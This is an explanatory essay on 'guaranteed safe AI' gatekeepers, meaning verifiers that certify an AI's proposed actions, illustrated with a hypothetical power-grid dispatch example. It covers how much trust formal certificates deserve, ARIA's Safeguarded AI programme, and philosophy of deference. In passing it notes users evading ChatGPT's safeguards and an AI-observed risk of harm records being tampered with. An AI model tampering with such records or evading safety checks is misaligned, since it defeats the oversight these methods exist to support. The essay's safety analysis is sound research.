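# Overtrust in "provably safe" verdicts: how much authority a formal guarantee deserves

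## What a gatekeeper does and what its verdict says

In AI safety research, a gatekeeper is a system that checks the actions an AI system proposes and allows only those it can certify as safe. To certify an action is to prove something about it mathematically, usually that the probability of a defined harm stays below a stated number. Gatekeepers belong to a family of designs called guaranteed safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined. The paper argues that if AI systems become at least as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, developers should have to demonstrate safety at least as strictly as existing standards require for those technologies.

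The proof in such a design is about a mathematical description of the world and a written definition of harm, either of which can be wrong or incomplete even if the proof is flawless. Someone who learns only that a system is "provably safe" may therefore believe more than the proof supports. Logic and engineering partly determine how much belief the verdict deserves, but people, organisations and courts may give it more or less.

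### From a proposed plan to a verdict

Suppose an AI plans each day's dispatch for a power grid, meaning which power stations run, at what output each hour, and how much spare capacity stands ready in case one fails. Every evening the AI submits the next day's plan to a gatekeeper, which either certifies that the probability of a blackout that day is at most one in a million or holds the plan back. If that bound held every day, the grid would black out less than once in 2,700 years on average. The grid is hypothetical, but *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) lists real-time power dispatch as a candidate use for a gatekeeper.

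The gatekeeper first needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the world. Here it would cover the transmission lines and their limits, the failure rates of the stations, the weather and the demand for electricity. It needs only enough detail to describe what could happen if the plan runs, in the terms that the definition of harm uses.

Some of those quantities have no reliable probabilities. Engineers can estimate from long records how often a turbine trips, but nobody has comparable records of how millions of households will behave on the first day of a new tariff. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The model can represent it as a range of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the plan then has to pass for every value in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for human behaviour in particular, because they doubt that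 anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. Engineers can also widen the ranges so that the model permits some impossible outcomes as well as every possible one. This over-approximation makes the gatekeeper err towards refusing plans.

The next component is the safety specification, the mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Someone has to define "blackout" in terms a computer can evaluate, such as a loss of supply to more than 100,000 homes for more than an hour, and choose the limit of one in a million.

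The verifier is a program that takes the plan, the world model and the specification and searches for a proof that the plan meets the limit. As a simple example, suppose each station fails on a given day with probability one in a thousand, independently of the others, and the plan carries enough reserve to survive any two failures. A blackout then requires at least three failures. With 19 stations there are 969 possible trios, and each has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing together, so the probability of a blackout that day is at most 0.97 in a million. This is under the limit, so the verifier issues a certificate, which is a record of the argument that another program can check. With 20 stations there are 1,140 trios and the bound rises to 1.14 in a million, which is over the limit. The verifier must then find a more precise argument, perhaps by showing that some trios of small stations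 can fail without causing a blackout, or refuse to certify the plan.

A gatekeeper's refusal means "not shown safe", which is weaker than "unsafe". The plan may be dangerous, the search may have run out of time, or the ranges in the model may be so wide that no plan could pass. The system still has to operate after a refusal, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can take over. They also want monitoring during operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate. On the grid, the backup that keeps the power on might be a costlier plan with far more reserve.

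Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues point to human-written proof checkers, only a few hundred lines of code long, that can pass or fail even a very long proof. So one opaque neural network can produce the plan and another can search for the proof, without anyone having to trust either. People still have to trust the world model, the specification and the trusted base, which is everything that must work for the guarantee to hold but that no one has proved correct, such as the checker, the hardware and the software that carries out the plan.

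### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together, and it satisfies these criteria:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
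- The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

Anything the verifier establishes holds only with respect to the world model. The verifier takes that model as an input, so it cannot determine whether the model covers all the relevant effects. People have to judge that by other means.

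An appendix gives the same definition in symbols. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. A world model *m* assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can represent the ranges described above. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier *V* computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*). The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in some permissible set. For the grid, the permissible set would run from 0 to one in a million, and ψ(π, *m*) would be the highest blackout probability that any distribution in *m* allows under the plan, calculated without the real grid as an input to any of these functions.

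The definition of "guaranteed" also covers both proofs of a strict upper bound and methods whose estimates are only certain to converge on the right answer if the computer runs for ever. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the space of possibilities the method has covered after a finite time. At level 9, the true probability of failure, relative to the model, provably does not exceed the stated one. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for humans to read. An operator who sees only the word "safe" cannot tell whether the verdict rests on a proved bound or a convergent estimate.

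### How a proof differs from a test

A formal proof is a chain of statements in a precise logical language, where each statement is an assumption or follows from earlier ones by a rule that a program can check. To find out whether the sum of two even numbers is always even, someone could try a million pairs and find no exception. Or they could write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and note that the sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which shows that it is even for every pair. Dalrymple drew the same contrast for software in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with his funder, ARIA, where he distinguished code that passes its tests from code that has a proof of correctness for all cases.

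Tests are weak evidence that something rare will not happen. Dalrymple notes that an evaluation that uncovers a problem is good evidence of a problem, while one that uncovers nothing gives little confidence that no problem exists. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release. To be 95% confident from experience alone that blackouts happen on fewer than one day in a million, a grid operator would need about three million days without one, or some 8,000 years.

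Simulated days are easy to generate, but a simulator is itself a world model, so running the plan through three million of them tests it against the simulator's assumptions. A proof covers more cases than simulation does without being more realistic. This matters for trust because a proof's thoroughness is easy to mistake for evidence about the real world. A day of real operation is weak statistical evidence, but it can show the people who built the model something they didn't expect.

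### The verdict as a conditional

What the verifier delivers is a theorem about *W*, the world model. What the control room wants is a fact about tomorrow. Written out in full, the verdict that connects them reads:

*If world model W and specification S are adequate and the trusted base works, the probability of harm is at most b.*

The conditional rests on a short chain of inequalities:

P(harm) ≤ P(*S* violated) ≤ worst case in *W* ≤ *b*

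The left-hand step holds if every harm that matters counts as a violation of *S*. A grid that sheds load in 90,000 homes every week never violates the specification above, but its customers would still call that harm. The middle step holds if the real probability of a violation is no higher than the worst one that *W* allows. The toy proof assumes that the stations fail independently, and a cold spell that freezes several gas plants together breaks that assumption. The certificate establishes only the right-hand step, and only if the proof the checker accepted is valid and the plan that runs is the one the proof was about. The certificate doesn't indicate how likely the "if" part is to be true.

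Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. They reply that any strategy for making AI safe must rest on some beliefs about the world, which could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator or the public can inspect them and object. This is a good reply, and explicit assumptions give formal methods a real advantage over an engineer's hunch. But they help only people who see them. By the time a verdict reaches a control room, a minister or a newspaper, it is usually just "safe" or "not shown safe", perhaps with the number attached, without the assumptions it depends on.

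### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most substantial attempt to build a gatekeeper was Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the plan in 2024. Frontier AI would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could certify. ARIA would then demonstrate the whole workflow in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

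The larger hope was that rival states and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, doing so would become rational if researchers came to agree that such systems could make advanced AI safe in under 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

In November 2025 ARIA explained why it had stopped the selection for an £18m award to develop the programme's machine-learning part. Dalrymple expected frontier models to have many of the needed abilities by default soon, and he thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. Nora Ammann, until then the programme's technical specialist, later succeeded him as director, and he became an adviser. ARIA also dropped its planned call for cyber-physical applications, such as power grids. On its programme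 page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that the advance of frontier models had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This seriously weakens the original idea, because a gatekeeper constrains only the AI that people choose to deploy through it.

Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirmed that the £18m had moved to tooling, an open-source kit for producing formally verified software and models at scale. She also judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy dispatch remains in an appendix of possible applications.

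*Safeguarded AI* (2026), the cybersecurity call that ARIA issued the same month, illustrates the labour that AI can save: verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. It also acknowledges what a proof leaves open: the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail in deployment. ARIA therefore set out to hire an independent team to attack whatever the funded teams had verified. Since then, it has backed eight projects with £22m, on targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones, and has moved the programme into a research area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

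So a world in which powerful AI acts only through gatekeepers is further off than it looked in 2024. Verdicts are still likely to multiply if AI makes proofs easy to produce, and Ammann wants people to be able to reuse them, so that a regulator can accept a vendor's safety case or one team can build on another's verified component. As proof search scales up, she writes, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Those are the parts most easily lost when a verdict is passed on.

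### Overtrust and undertrust

The warrant for a verdict is the degree of belief in it that the evidence justifies, however strongly people believe it. Overtrust means relying on a verdict more than its warrant justifies, and undertrust means relying on it less.

A grid operator overtrusts the gatekeeper if she treats its certified risk of "one in a million" as her grid's actual risk and so cancels the contracts for the generators that would restart the network after a collapse. The actual risk may be many times higher, because the certified figure leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. She also overtrusts it if she assumes "safe" covers sabotage when the specification and the model cover only weather, demand and equipment failure. Her colleague undertrusts it if he rejects certified plans on principle and uses his own, which nobody has analysed and which fail more often.

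An operator can make either error without a blackout, and the absence of blackouts is a poor guide to which one she is making. Suppose the true risk of a blackout is one in 10,000 per day, a hundred times the certified figure. The grid still has about a 96% chance of getting through a year without a blackout, and after such a year the operator will probably trust the gatekeeper more than she did at the start.

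How much should anyone rely on a verdict that depends on an unproved assumption, and what leads people, organisations and legal systems to rely on it more than they should?

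## How much a certificate can lower the estimated risk

A grid operator who receives a certificate for tomorrow's plan has to combine the certified bound with her doubts about the assumptions behind it. The assumptions are either adequate or inadequate, so the probability of harm is the sum of what each case contributes:

P(harm) = P(assumptions adequate) × P(harm if adequate) + P(assumptions inadequate) × P(harm if inadequate)

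The certificate guarantees that P(harm if adequate) is no higher than the certified bound, *b*. Write *q* for the probability that the assumptions are inadequate and *h* for the probability of harm if they are. Then:

P(harm) ≤ (1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *h*

The verifier computes only *b*. This way of reading a risk estimate comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which applied it to scientific reports on possible catastrophes. In the paper, a model is adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. A world model can therefore be adequate without being exactly true, as Newtonian mechanics is for many purposes.

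Suppose the certified bound is one in a million, the operator puts the chance that the assumptions are inadequate at 1%, and inadequate assumptions would mean a blackout on 1% of days. Then *q* × *h* is one in 10,000 and the total risk is 101 in a million, about a hundred times the certified figure. If the verifier tightens the bound to one in a billion, the total falls only to about 100 in a million. Almost all the remaining risk comes from *q* × *h*, which further proof from the same assumptions does not reduce.

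The certificate still lowers the estimated risk a lot. If unanalysed plans would also black out the grid on 1% of days, the estimate falls from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. That is a factor of 1/*q*, the largest reduction any bound could give with the same doubt about the assumptions.

When a risk estimate is very small, it is easy to overlook the chance that the estimate is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

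### How often careful arguments are wrong

Nobody can measure *q* for a particular certificate, but there is some evidence on how often careful technical work contains serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions, which affected about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Based on a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also looked at hospitals, where staff got the dose wrong in 1–2% of drug administrations, and at a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or transcription.

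These figures make it hard to defend a *q* of one in a million for any argument of ordinary length, though none of them is about gatekeepers. A grid model that engineers have compared with decades of records may be more reliable than the average biomedical paper, and a model of how millions of people respond to a new AI system may be much less reliable. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the estimate rises to one in a million.

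"Probing the Improbable", by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A machine-checked proof makes mistakes in the calculations very unlikely, but it does not prevent mistakes in the theory or the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and a flawless proof about their model would have certified that prediction, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

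Their case study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider shows why *h* matters as well. A key safety paper put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. It did contain a flaw, because it ignored the fact that only people on surviving planets can observe that planets survive. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this, and their corrected estimate was lower still, under one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so *q* alone is not the risk. But *h* is harder to estimate. A grid operator can look at how often comparable grids fail, but there is little such evidence for a system with no precedent.

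Doubt about an argument raises a risk estimate of one in a million, because almost any other value is higher. For a middling estimate, it is fair to object that doubt could also lower the figure, since a flawed argument may have overstated the risk. The same doubt applies to the method itself. Ord and colleagues suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported risks at face value. Even then, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes about one in ten million.

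### Why *q* never reaches zero

In the late 1980s, computer scientists argued over whether program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, could ever remove all doubt. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, while a program running on a machine is part of a physical, causal process. Only experience can show what a physical process will do, and experience never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable and general method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

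Ten verification researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee, and argued that his reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had made such claims. He separated absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems and is never conclusive. He wrote that he did not think verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee performance.

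The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the matter the following autumn. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, agreed with Fetzer that theorems are about mathematical models, and gave the name "Fallacy of Identification" to the habit of confusing a model with the thing it models. But he saw this as the ordinary condition of applied mathematics, which supports justified belief about bridges and planets without certainty. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. Modelling the people who use a computer, and the surroundings in which it runs, he thought far harder. (His article also showed how easily a condition gets lost. It quoted Hoare as claiming that all the consequences of executing a program follow from its text by deduction. A mathematician, Richard Dudley, wrote in to point out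 that Hoare had said "in any given environment".)

*The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a 1989 draft by the computer scientist John McCarthy, distinguishes specifications of a program from specifications that also cover its surroundings. Its example is a program that clears aircraft to land. One specification concerns only the program's inputs, outputs and internal data: the program must not clear an aircraft until the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies this is a mathematical question about its text. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. That depends on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of pilots and the absence of aircraft that aren't using the system, so a proof needs a mathematical theory of all of these. A gatekeeper that has to limit actual blackouts needs a specification of this second kind, so its proof is open to doubt about whether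 the theory of the surroundings is accurate, which is harder to resolve than doubt about the program.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, briefly refutes Fetzer's claim that verification is impossible, taken literally. If the specification is a statement that is always true, the proof that a real program satisfies it takes one step. But the operator learns nothing from that proof, and Fetzer's point still holds for any specification that constrains what happens in the world. He was right that *q* is above zero for every proof of such a specification, though his critics were right that this doesn't settle how large it is. It may be tiny for a small program on a well-tested chip and large for a forecast of how people will behave. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, concludes that people must deal with every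 assumption somehow, though not necessarily by formal proof. His examples include compilers, overheating parts and encryption.

### What a second certificate adds

An operator who wants to reduce *q* might ask for a second certificate. How much it helps depends on what it has in common with the first. Suppose her 1% doubt consists of 0.1 percentage points for the background theory, 0.8 for the world model and specification, and 0.1 for the proof and the tools that checked it. A second verifier, written by different people but using the same world model, can remove at most the last 0.1 points.

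A second certificate based on a different world model can lower the estimated risk much more. The one-in-a-million bound holds if either model is adequate, so the risk can exceed it only if both are wrong. If each model has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are fully independent, both are wrong one time in 10,000. The table keeps *h* at 1% throughout.

| What stands behind the plan | Chance that no adequate model does | Daily blackout risk, per million |
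|---|---|---|
| One certificate | 1% | 101 |
| Two verifiers, same world model | 0.9% | 91 |
| Two models; if one is wrong, a one-in-five chance the other is too | 0.2% | 21 |
| Two fully independent models | 0.01% | 2 |

Two certificates are rarely fully independent. Teams who learned from the same textbooks and fitted their models to the same demand records are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If both teams assume that failures are independent, a single cold spell can invalidate both certificates.

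The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combines three arguments that would fail for different reasons. Giddings and Mangano first argued that several physical theories imply any black hole would decay rapidly. If that is wrong, a second argument makes it unlikely that a stable black hole could be dangerous in the collider and yet harmless when cosmic rays produce it. If that is wrong too, the long survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars limits how fast a black hole could grow. Ord and colleagues judged the combination significantly stronger than any of its parts, but with the whole Earth at stake, they still thought too much doubt remained for the safety report to be the final word.

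### What a clean record teaches

The figure of 101 in a million expresses the operator's uncertainty and may not be the blackout rate of any real grid. On the numbers above, blackouts almost never happen if the assumptions are adequate, and happen about every hundred days if they are not. A few months of operation should help show which is the case.

Suppose the grid runs for 300 days without a blackout. The chance of such a run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the assumptions are inadequate, and almost 100% if they are adequate. Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how likely it made the run, lowers the operator's probability that the assumptions are inadequate from 1% to about 0.05%. Her estimate of tomorrow's risk falls to about 6 in a million.

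Now suppose that inadequate assumptions would cause a blackout on only one day in 10,000. The chance of 300 clean days is then 97% even if the assumptions are inadequate, so her 1% doubt falls only to 0.97%. She has learned almost nothing from the record about whether the model is right. Her daily risk is still only about 2 in a million, because blackouts would be rare even if the assumptions were inadequate. That low probability offers little reassurance if the rare event is much worse than a blackout.

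After 300 days without a blackout, a 1% initial doubt about whether the assumptions are adequate adds at most about 12 in a million to the estimated daily risk. It adds that much if inadequate assumptions would mean a blackout about once in 300 days. It takes roughly ten years without a blackout to bring the most it could add, at any blackout rate, below one in a million per day.

This arithmetic assumes that the chance of a blackout under bad assumptions is the same every day. If the flaw matters only in a cold spell that comes once in 20 years, 300 mild days provide no evidence about it. The system itself can also change conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars with a good safety record. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around the cars once they are used to them, and the record then no longer applies.

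The operator can learn faster by watching smaller events, as Ord and colleagues suggest for risk estimates in general. Under the assumptions of the simple grid proof, two of the 19 stations fail on the same day at most about once in 16 years. If this happened twice in the first year, which has about a one in 500 chance under those assumptions, she would have strong evidence that the failures aren't independent, without any blackout.

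### Bounds computed over many world models

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple discount for a world model that may be wrong. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a plan has been proved safe in the model for *n* steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 24 hourly steps and an ε of one in 10,000, that is 99.76%. The discount is cautious because it counts every model error as a disaster. But certifying a risk of at most one in a million for the whole day would require an ε of about four in 100 million per hour, and somebody would have to justify that number.

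They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This gives some reason to think that a good model could exist, but no reason to think that a given certificate is based on one.

Their main remedy is a world model that uses ranges in place of single probabilities (imprecise probabilities), which amounts to using many models at once. The certified bound then covers some of the doubt about the assumptions. In the grid example, engineers could drop the assumption of independence and allow any three stations to fail together with a probability up to ten times higher. The bound for 19 stations rises from 0.97 to 9.7 in a million. If the wider model halves the doubt to 0.5%, the total risk is about 60 in a million, against 101 before. The plan deserves more trust with this weaker certificate, although it would now fail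 a limit of one in a million.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how a verifier could compute such a cautious bound from data. They picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. If one member has the true theory, the highest forecast of harm is at least as high as the true one, even if nobody knows who is right. The average forecast can understate the danger if that member is in the minority.

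The method weights theories by plausibility. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. The result is its posterior weight. In the simpler version of the method, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The verifier picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and after enough data, that theory's forecast of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

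The more realistic version lets the data depend on earlier events, as it would on a grid whose plans pass through a gatekeeper. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never too low, at any time or for any action.

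The guarantee can make the verifier very cautious. With a million equally weighted theories and a δ of 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million. The verifier must then take into account almost any theory that the data have not yet made extremely unlikely, including some that predict danger everywhere.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions whose average rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits. A reward above a threshold caused an "explosion" that ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps with each type of guardrail. With a small α, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually understated the danger of actions with a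 true 50% chance of explosion. At middling values, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed frequent explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk, because 25 actions in a row at 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

In this experiment, the hidden pattern was always one of the 1,024 that the agent considered, so the true theory was on its list. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. If its prior weight is zero and the observations are independent, the posterior weight settles on the theories that come closest to predicting the data, which may still be wrong about harm. For example, if every theory on the list assumes that power stations fail independently, a mild year's data will favour the theories with the most accurate failure rates,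 but none of them will predict what happens in the cold spell.

A subtler gap is in how harm is recorded. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when the records show harm. The two agree while the records are accurate, but once the recording fails, the data wrongly favour the second theory. The paper suggests continuing to consider both theories and treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

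Computing over many models does shrink *q*. A set that includes the original model is no more likely to miss the truth than the original model alone. The remaining *q* is doubt about the set, which the calculation leaves out because the prior weights of the listed theories add up to one. Engineers could add a catch-all theory, "none of the others is right", with a weight of 1% and a 1% daily chance of blackout. The cautious rule would then give a risk of 1% every day and certify nothing. Averaging over the theories would give about one in 10,000, the same as the original formula and still far over the limit. Anyone who wants certificates at one in a million therefore has to leave out the catch-all until the record or better evidence has cut its weight, and anyone who relies on those certificates has to add it back.

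## When it is reasonable to defer to a formal verdict

The operator who has to add that doubt back is badly placed to measure it. She did not build the world model, could not read most of it in an evening, and has to approve or reject tomorrow's plan before midnight. She will often defer, adopting the verdict in place of her own judgement. Philosophers have long argued about when deference is reasonable, mostly with doctors and scientists in mind. They use the term "epistemic authority" for someone whose word on what to believe deserves deference.

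*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) compares several definitions of epistemic authority. On one of them, A is an authority for B in a domain if B correctly believes that A is in a substantially better position to reach the truth, or some other intellectual good, in that domain. Someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, and a virologist's authority does not extend to plumbing. For a gatekeeper, the main difficulty is specifying the domain.

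### Believing on other people's evidence

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and some of it takes years of training to understand. If lacking the evidence made these beliefs irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational. He concludes that a layperson can have good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it.

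A person's reasons for deferring to an expert show that the expert has done the necessary work, but they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. So a chain in which each person relies on the next has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig gives the layperson little room to object to an expert. She may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge it, and she may have to accept that it is bad even though it still looks good to her. Checking on the expert still leaves her dependent on experts, since the way to check a cardiologist is to ask other doctors. She may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree and she cannot rank them, she has to suspend judgement or, if she must decide, choose on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational.

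### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A grid operator is not quite a layperson, because she usually has some relevant reasons of her own. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked out what should happen to such reasons in the case of political authority. As *The Service Conception* states it, his main condition is that people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them if they let the authority guide them than if they don't. Another condition confines this to matters where getting the answer right counts for more than deciding for oneself. An authority that meets such conditions gives people a "preemptive" reason, which takes the place of their own. A driver at a red light stops because the law requires it, without weighing her hurry against the price of a ticket. (Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, later granted that the account might look too thin, and modified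 parts of it.)

Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in a 2012 book. She holds that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a layperson's other reasons on the question, not simply be added to them. The layperson doesn't forget her own reasons, but she stops using them. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists a companion condition that if the authority had believed something different, the layperson would have had reason to believe that instead. Zagzebski justifies this deference by the layperson's own conscientious judgement that she will do better by believing the authority than by working the matter out herself.

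The main argument for replacement is based on track records. Suppose a gatekeeper is wrong about one plan in 100, the operator alone is wrong about one in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about roughly 11 plans in 100, and the gatekeeper will be right in 92% of those disagreements. An operator who sometimes overrides the gatekeeper therefore does worse than one who always defers. Zagzebski supports the point with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. People guess green about 75% of the time and are right about 62% of the time, whereas rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

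Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it supports replacement. She argues that people would do as well as the rats if they kept all their own reasons and gave the authority's word enough weight to always outweigh them. They could do better by following the authority except when its claims are highly doubtful. That policy requires them to keep using their other evidence, because a claim can look doubtful only in light of other beliefs. Zagzebski's own example is a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski replies that a patient may stop regarding such a doctor as an authority, and Lackey answers that a patient who notices the problem has already started weighing evidence.

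Lackey also points out that people who defer completely have no reason to gather evidence of their own, so if they later lose faith in their authority, they are left with almost no evidence. Her alternative, usually called the total-evidence view, is to treat experts as advisers. Jurors do this when they hear expert witnesses for both sides and weigh the testimony with the rest of the evidence.

Grundmann (2021) defends replacement in *Preemptive Authority*, arguing that a layperson should not use her own reasons from within the expert's field because the expert handles those reasons better. Grundmann adds that some outrageous expert claims are true, so outrage alone is a poor ground for rejecting one. The layperson can still use reasons from outside the field, for example that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a logical mistake, or that the claim has false consequences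 for some other subject.

Another defence is that weighing risks double counting, because a layperson's reason gets used twice if it is added to the conclusion of an expert who has already taken it into account. Jäger doubts that anyone has made this argument precise, and he thinks it often fails because experts haven't considered everything. He retells a story about the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully worked out a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński followed, and never learned whether the instructor had considered his calculations.

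Raz's version of the track-record argument depends heavily on the assumption that "there is no other relevant information available". In the arithmetic above, the gatekeeper is right in 92% of disagreements, averaged over plans that the operator cannot tell apart. If she can identify plans where she has relevant information that the gatekeeper lacks, that average no longer settles whether she should defer to it on those plans.

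### The certificate and the frozen thermometer

Suppose the gatekeeper certifies tomorrow's plan, and the operator notices that one of the weather stations feeding the world model has reported the same temperature, to a tenth of a degree, for two days.

On Hardwig's view, she should ask an engineer who understands the model what this means rather than decide for herself, and she should accept the answer even if she still feels uneasy. That is sensible advice if an engineer is on duty.

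Zagzebski's view is harder to apply. If the operator still thinks she is likelier to reach the truth by believing the gatekeeper than by working it out herself, her worry doesn't count and she approves the plan. If the frozen reading makes her stop regarding the gatekeeper as an authority for the night, she may use her own judgement. The view doesn't settle which she should do. Grundmann's version does a little better, because a broken thermometer is arguably a reason from outside the field, much like learning that a witness was looking the wrong way. It has no bearing on how grids behave or how to calculate a probability.

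On Lackey's view, she weighs it. If such a reading is ten times as likely when the model's assumptions have failed for tomorrow as when they hold, her probability that they have failed rises from 1% to about 9%. With the formula for combining that probability with the certified bound, the estimated risk of a blackout rises from about 100 in a million to about 900 in a million. That may well justify buying more reserve for the day.

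The double-counting worry is serious when her doubt rests on information the model already uses. If she is nervous because the forecast is cold, and the model already uses that forecast, she should leave it out. A vague feeling that it's going to be a bad week deserves little weight on any of these views. If she has such feelings only a fifth more often when the assumptions have failed than when they hold, her doubt should rise from 1% to about 1.2%. She would be undertrusting the certificate if she threw out the plan on that basis.

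So the two camps would give similar advice on most nights, and they differ mainly over who should do the weighing. The defenders of replacement have a fair point, which Lackey quotes from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, that someone who keeps deliberating after receiving good advice gives herself the chance to rationalise it away. On a grid, this danger is greater when the gatekeeper refuses a cheap plan, because the operator has a budget reason to find fault with the refusal. A sensible rule for her might be to treat refusals as binding and approvals as evidence, so that her own reasons can only make her more cautious. She would then pay for reserve she didn't need on nights when the proof search merely ran out of time.

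### Authority on the inference and authority on the premises

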